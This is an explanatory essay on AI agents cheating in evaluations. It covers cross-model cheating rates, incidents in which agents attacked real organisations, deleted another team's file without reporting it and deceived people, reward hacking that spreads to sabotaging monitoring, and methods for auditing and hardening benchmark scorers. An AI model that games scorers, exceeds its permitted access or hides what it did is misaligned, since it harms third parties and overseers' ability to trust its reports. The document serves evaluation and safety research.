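The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives evidence that systems able to use the same hole differ in how often they do so, which would mean the hole is not the whole explanation. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched the tracker in December 2026. It put 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and measured how often each one cheated on ordinary tasks.

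*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one task in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The tracker's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it.

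| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so models ranked next to each other could easily swap places. But neither chance nor the scenarios, which were the same for every model, can plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that how a developer trains a particular model matters.

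Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but Faisal says it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. A model could also score low partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

The models look much more alike when compared by whether they ever cheated rather than how often. Kouremetis and colleagues found that 21 of their 22 models cheated at least once on the same 23 challenges when the instructions didn't forbid it. People will tend to blame the test if they look at whether a model ever cheats, but the model if they look at how often.

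### Finding a route and taking it

A cheating rate mixes two things, which Summerfield and colleagues call capability and propensity. Let f be the chance that a model finds a hole, and t the chance that it uses a hole it has found. Then

cheating rate = f × t.

Suppose model A finds 90% of the loopholes in an evaluation and uses 10% of those it finds, while model B finds 10% and uses 90%. Both cheat 9% of the time. If the next version of each model finds every loophole but uses the same share of those it finds, A's rate rises to 10% and B's to 90%. An evaluator who had recorded only the 9% rate would have had no warning of B's increase.

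GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate is almost certainly due to a low t. The same model broke into AISI's hardened simulated network in every run it completed, so it almost certainly noticed that it could delete a file. The highest rates probably also reflect readiness more than skill, at least in scenarios like that one.

Evaluators can measure how often a model exploits the holes it finds by making them so easy to find that it almost always does. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable hacks in command-line tasks, so a program can record whether a model used one without a person or another model judging the transcript. Efroni also varies how much the prompt tells the model about the hack, to test whether instructions prevent exploits that the prompt's author didn't anticipate. To measure how often a model finds holes, evaluators could ask it to look for them and report them.

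The distinction between f and t may explain why studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero lists two studies that found they generally do, one with an exception for GPT models and the other for Claude models, and a third study that found the opposite. Greater ability raises f, but t depends on training and on how much the model needs a shortcut to succeed. Rogero also cites evidence that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions, so measuring t only on easy tasks can underestimate it for harder ones.

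### What gets into the record

Both sides argue from stories that were not randomly sampled, including those Lehman and colleagues chose for their collection. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents from public posts and labels them "Reports, not verified events". Someone had to notice each incident and choose to write about it. Even so, a language model rated 40.7% of them as doing no real damage and only 3.4% as severe. Only 217 (6.0%) were classed as reward hacking. The famous cases are therefore a poor guide to what usually happens.

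Knowing how a case turned out also affects how people judge it. Baruch Fischhoff tested this in the 1970s with a passage about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. As *Hindsight bias* explains, five groups of students estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four groups had each been told that a different outcome was the real one, and the fifth had been told nothing about the outcome. According to MediaCat's *I knew it all along*, knowing the outcome raised estimates of its probability by an average of 11%, apparently meaning percentage points. A later experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found a similar difference. Estimates averaged 60.66% in hindsight and 49.54% in foresight.

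Hindsight bias is well known but may not replicate reliably. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists three replications of Fischhoff's work, of which one, with 890 participants, succeeded and two failed. People may also be able to correct for the bias. In the later experiment, participants who already knew the outcome lowered their average estimate from 58.85% to 49.22% when asked to judge as if they didn't.

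An effect of this size is a reason to distrust claims that a flaw was obvious, but it doesn't excuse every designer. A reviewer who would have given a flaw a 50% chance of being noticed might say 61% after seeing an agent use it. That shift is too small to make an obscure flaw look obvious. Designers and companies also have an interest in calling their own mistakes unforeseeable, which creates a bias in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues reasonably say that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise, but that doesn't make them good judges of whether someone else would have been surprised.

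One of the most popular stories shouldn't count as evidence. In it, the army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. The network works perfectly until someone tries new pictures. The tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty scenes on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather. The story has circulated for decades in versions that disagree about the details, and nobody has produced the original study.

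The other story is about a simulation that the US Air Force denied running. Tucker Hamilton, an Air Force colonel, told a conference in May 2023 about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying targets. In his account, the drone killed its operator, who kept calling off strikes. After its trainers penalized that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using. Following the Air Force's denial, Hamilton said he had been describing a thought experiment.

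Both stories describe failures that could happen. Rogero cites a documented equivalent of the tank story, in which a system meant to detect pneumonia in chest scans had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia cases. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Other people can examine that study, but nobody can count the steps in the drone's plan or ask whether a reviewer would have caught the flaw, because there was no drone and no test. Even a real case can lack the records needed to answer such questions, as the dispute over the AI Scientist's time limit showed.

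### How far the choice is real

An exploit requires both a flaw in the evaluation and an agent able and ready to use it. Because neither is enough alone, the credit or blame can't be divided into shares between them.

Changing either the model or the setup can have a very large effect. Gray Swan tested different models on the same scenarios, and the highest rate was about 78 times the lowest. When OpenAI kept the models fixed and changed the setup, attacks on out-of-scope systems fell by a factor of more than 100. The two experiments measured different behaviour, so comparing them doesn't show which factor matters more.

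Only extreme cases are purely the designer's error, like the empty list, which took almost no search to find, or purely the optimizer's creativity, like the Jacobian counterexample, which didn't depend on a flaw. For cases in between, it is more useful to decide what to fix. Repairing a test removes one flaw, while changing a model's readiness to cheat affects what it does with flaws that nobody has noticed yet. That readiness can also affect other behaviour. Rogero describes an Anthropic study in which models that learned to reward hack became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Even an easily found flaw can therefore do lasting damage if training rewards a model for exploiting it.

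## What designers can foresee about a capable optimizer

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. Two of its co-authors worked at OpenAI. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, the paper anticipated that an agent might cheat by capturing a flag through "an unrelated shortcut", such as a different and easier flaw. The benchmark therefore counted a run as a success only if a second agent read the transcript and judged that the first had used the intended flaw.

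The designers correctly predicted that agents would look for shortcuts. They did not predict that agents would read about the judge and attack another company to learn how to fool the judge, in runs where OpenAI wasn't using it.

A designer can try to predict that some agent will find an unintended solution (occurrence), what type of solution it will be (kind), and the exact steps the agent will take (route). A designer who expects only that something will go wrong can read transcripts and limit the damage an agent could do. One who knows the kind can build a check for it, as the ExploitGym team did, and one who knows the route can close it. Sims predicted the kind when he warned that evolving creatures would exploit any leak of energy.

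### Knowing the winner but not the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails when a writer tries to imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* argues from the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have known its moves in advance. But they knew it would try to win, and the stronger it became, the more confident they could be that it would succeed.

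In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns, because you believe that your friend wants you to catch your flight and that they drive well enough and know the city.

A thought experiment on Arbital compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a player that picks its moves at random using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to do worse, because it has probably seen something you missed. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one. Similarly, when a strong agent does something odd and scores well, the odd behavior deserves a closer look from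 its evaluator.

A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that a patient person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and predict every move. This is true, but it would take far too long to be practical. It also suggests that a designer can instead run the optimizer somewhere harmless and watch what it does.

### Where the argument fails

The chess argument fits AlphaGo well, since people could expect it to win without expecting move 37. It fits the boat race only if the observer knows the boat's actual goal. An observer who thought the goal was to finish the race would have predicted wrongly, while one who knew it was to collect points could have predicted a high score and doubted that the boat would finish.

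Many other cases have little to do with superior intelligence. Evolution was not more intelligent than Sims, and falling over is a simple way to move. Anthropic reports that in its 2026 security incidents, Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords and did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities. A competent security tester would have tried the same things early on. Designers missed such routes because they had not looked or because there were too many places to look, and Vinge's argument is not an excuse for missing them.

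An optimizer can also be unpredictable because it is mistaken. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, and an observer who assumed they would choose their best option would have expected that.

According to Arbital, a capable optimizer can be predictable in a domain that is simple and closed enough. For example, nobody can surprise a competent opponent at tic-tac-toe. A designer can list every route an agent could take in an environment that small, but few useful tests are so simple.

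### What happens after a designer blocks a route

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky argues that when designers block one route to a goal, an optimizer will often take the most similar route that isn't blocked. Suppose designers tell an AI to make people happy, and it gives them heroin. If the designers then penalize giving people heroin, the AI finds another drug or trick with much the same effect.

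Blocking an unintended solution removes one option but not the reason it scored well. Suppose the intended solution earns 60 points and three unintended ones earn 100, 99 and 98. If the designer blocks the best one, the optimizer can still earn 99. The intended solution becomes the best choice only after the designer has blocked everything that scores above 60.

The argument applies only when the optimizer searches for whatever serves its goal, the domain is too complicated for anyone to list all the similar routes, and the designer cannot say exactly what counts as a good result. In tic-tac-toe, no other square is equivalent to the centre, so a player banned from taking it has no similar move to use instead. In chess, the rules define winning exactly, so nobody has to keep revising the definition.

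As Yudkowsky would expect, when a new score ruled out tall towers in Krcah's jumping experiment, evolution produced poles that kicked up their own feet. But Sims's repair worked the first time, because the clock started after the creatures had fallen, so no way of falling over could raise their score. Before relying on a repair, a designer can ask whether routes similar to the blocked one would still score well.

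Yudkowsky's preferred remedy is to list what the AI may do instead of what it may not. This is safer, but the items on the list can have flaws too. OpenAI's agents had permission to use its package repository, and they reached the internet through it.

### How some predictions turned out

NIST (2025) warned that cheating could become a bigger problem if more capable models are also better at finding new ways to cheat. The table compares this with predictions from other cases.

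| Who | What they expected | Most specific level they got right | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layzell, evolving oscillators | circuits might pick up the hum of the mains | kind | radio waves from nearby PCs |
| OpenAI's hide-and-seek team | no new strategy once hiders locked the ramps away | none | seekers riding on boxes |
| threecreepio, on Super Mario Bros. | no way for players to run their own code | none | the route found in 2026 |
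| NIST, 2025 | new ways to cheat | occurrence | attacks on real organisations |
| ExploitGym's makers, May 2026 | unrelated shortcuts | kind | the message boards and the attack on Hugging Face |
| AISI, before its network exercise | cheating, with internet access an acceptable risk | occurrence | agents deceiving real people |

Designers can easily predict that some agent will do something unintended, because across thousands of runs one almost certainly will. But nobody in the table predicted the route that later became famous. Even Ajeya Cotra, who knew the Hugging Face attack had happened, imagined something much smaller.

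The table makes designers look worse at foreseeing routes than they are, because a route that someone predicts usually goes unreported. Layzell foresaw one exact route, the mains hum, and blocked it. Evaluators who remove an answer file before a test also usually go unreported.

### Impossible tasks

Designers can most easily foresee trouble from tasks that nobody can solve as intended. In 2024, o1-preview took over a management service after its target failed to start. In 2026, an agent attacked AISI's infrastructure after AISI misconfigured the agent's task. Also in 2026, agents with impossible ExploitGym tasks started the message board that led to the Hugging Face attack.

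An agent can't earn its reward on an impossible task by working honestly, so it either gives up or spends its remaining time on routes the designer didn't intend. Wijk and colleagues describe this happening in ExploitGym. Because the tasks involved flaws in existing software, stuck agents often thought of downloading another version or looking online for instructions. That led them to the package repository, where they noticed one another.

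ExploitGym's makers knew that some tasks might be impossible. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* quotes their paper's warning that agents might fail because of "non-exploitable vulnerabilities" and explains that some flaws let an attacker crash a program but do nothing more.

A designer can prove that a task is possible by supplying a program that solves it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends this and names impossible tasks and shortcuts as the usual signs of a badly built task. Some of ExploitGym's Linux tasks came with a known exploit, but most of the benchmark came from bug reports that showed only how to trigger the flaw. Keeping only the tasks with known solutions would have made the benchmark much smaller and less useful for measuring whether models can do what people have not yet done.

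Another option is to let the agent stop. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* lists this among the lessons of the attack, and OpenAI says it now rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. But a scorer that rewards stopping has to check why the agent stopped. Some of τ-bench's airline tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

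Evaluators can also test agents with tasks that are impossible within the rules. After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulated security exercise that could be solved only by leaving the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It also thinks its tests probably have other gaps.

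### What a hundred trial runs miss

Suppose an environment has 1,000 possible unintended routes, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any one run. The chance that a particular route appears at least once in *n* runs is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a particular route | Routes seen, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | about 95 |
| 10,000 | 63% | about 630 |
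| 100,000 | 99.995% | nearly all |

A designer who does 100 trial runs will see about ten of the roughly 1,000 unintended routes. Fixing those ten lowers the share of runs that contain an unintended solution only from about 10% to 9.9%, because about 990 routes remain, but the designer may feel that the environment has become much safer.

Almost every odd run in the trial shows a different route, so many more routes probably remain to be found. If the same few kept turning up, the trial would probably have found the common ones.

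Training can make rare routes common. Suppose a route first appears after 10,000 runs on average, and each time it scores, training doubles its chance of appearing. It then appears again after about another 5,000 runs, then 2,500, and so on. After about 20,000 runs, the agent uses it most of the time. Real training is less regular, because routes compete with one another and with honest solutions, but a route that no tester saw can still become common this way.

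It is also unrealistic to assume that every route is equally likely. A route with a 5% chance per run would almost certainly appear in 100 trials, but a test that small would often miss rare routes.

Evaluations can now be large enough for evaluators to find rare routes by accident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. In its first search of about 141,000 runs, Anthropic found six that attacked real systems, or one in 23,500. At that rate, 100 trial runs would have had about a 0.4% chance of including one. But the six runs came from no more than three exercises, where the rate must have been much higher. Checking how those exercises were built would have been more useful than adding runs at random.

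### Auditing benchmarks before agents use them

Zhu and colleagues turned this kind of checking into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether only an agent with the ability being measured can solve a task, whether a passing score means that the agent succeeded, and whether the published results explain any remaining flaws. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. On one benchmark, an agent that solved nothing would have received full marks.

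The same group used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, the security benchmark on which CAISI caught agents flooding a server. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes two main repairs. The first began when an agent built on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept passing a difficult task, which looked suspicious. The agent was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but it was contacting the server directly. After the repair, which affected three tasks, success rates fell by up to 10%.

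The second repair changed how database attacks are scored. The scorer had checked a log for a sign of the attack, which could appear even if the attack had no effect. The new version requires the agent to extract real data. The change affected nine tasks, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%. That figure presumably refers only to the affected tasks, because changing nine of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks could lower the overall success rate by at most 22.5 percentage points. Neither repair dealt with the server flooding that CAISI found.

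People can't apply a long checklist to every new benchmark, so several groups gave the job to AI agents in 2026. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditor called BenchJack. It maps where a benchmark relies on anything an agent can influence, looks for known types of flaw, and tries to get a high score without doing the tasks to confirm that the flaws are real. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

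BenchJack also directly tests Yudkowsky's argument. After another agent patched the benchmarks, the original exploits almost stopped working. But when BenchJack looked for new ones, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The patches worked better on benchmarks that were well designed to begin with. They were easy to get around where, for example, the agent and the scorer shared a machine. The team repeated the process on four better-designed benchmarks, and within three rounds fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable. BenchJack found nothing more to exploit on two of them, though another auditor might.

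Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, looked for a wider range of faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their auditor reported major issues, defined as those that make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% for mathematics and 42.2% for safety and alignment. Some of these reports are wrong, as the team checked 11 findings by hand and fully confirmed 8. Even so, a designer should expect a large benchmark to contain some impossible tasks.

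The auditor found 14 of 21 flaws that the maintainers of one benchmark had fixed independently. The team also compared it with BenchGuard, a tool presented in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) that checks a benchmark's own materials for inconsistencies. On one set of 24 known flaws, the newer auditor found 15 and BenchGuard found 13. If two auditors each found two thirds of the flaws and their misses were independent, together they would find eight ninths. Auditors built on the same model probably miss many of the same flaws, so adding a second one would help less than this.

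### When the auditor is weaker than the optimizer

If a weaker chess player can't foresee a stronger one's moves, an auditor built on today's models may miss the routes that tomorrow's models find. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested this. They had a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, attack and repair the scorers of 102 command-line tasks for up to 15 rounds. Stronger models then attacked the results. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5:

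| State of the tasks | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded when the model could read the scorer | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| scorer moved out of the agent's reach | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| after 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| after 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The weaker model's repairs helped even against a stronger attacker, partly because an auditor can be less capable than the optimizer if it has more information. Luna could read the scorer's code while looking for flaws. Without that access, its repairs were much less effective, and Opus 5's success rate in attacks where it could read the scorer rose from 63.1% to 91.2%.

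Another reason is that many flaws are ordinary, and an auditor doesn't need great ability to find them. In a separate audit, Zeng and colleagues had agents look for ways to pass 1,860 tasks without solving them. The agents succeeded on 22% without seeing any scorer's code, and many of those tasks had several unrelated flaws. Removing such flaws leaves an optimizer with fewer and harder routes.

But the objection is still reasonable. After 15 rounds, an attacker that could read the scorer still won more than half the time, and the later rounds helped less than the early ones. The stronger models were only moderately stronger than Luna, so the experiment provides little evidence about an optimizer far more capable than its auditor.

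Auditors have to foresee unexpected honest solutions as well as cheating, because hardening a scorer can also make it reject good answers. To prevent this, the team had a model review each repair, replayed known honest solutions against it, and had a model try the task afresh. With all three checks, 91.2% of honest attempts passed after the last round, compared with 71.2% with none and 87.6% when only the replays were dropped. One repair accepted all 11 known solutions to a task but would have rejected a new one, which the team discovered only because a model tried the task afresh.

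Some defences work even when designers cannot predict the route. Moving the scorer out of the agent's reach blocks every route that depends on altering it, including those no auditor has thought of. Anthropic likewise believes its incidents would not have happened if its test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI also thought its agents were isolated, so evaluators need to test the isolation.
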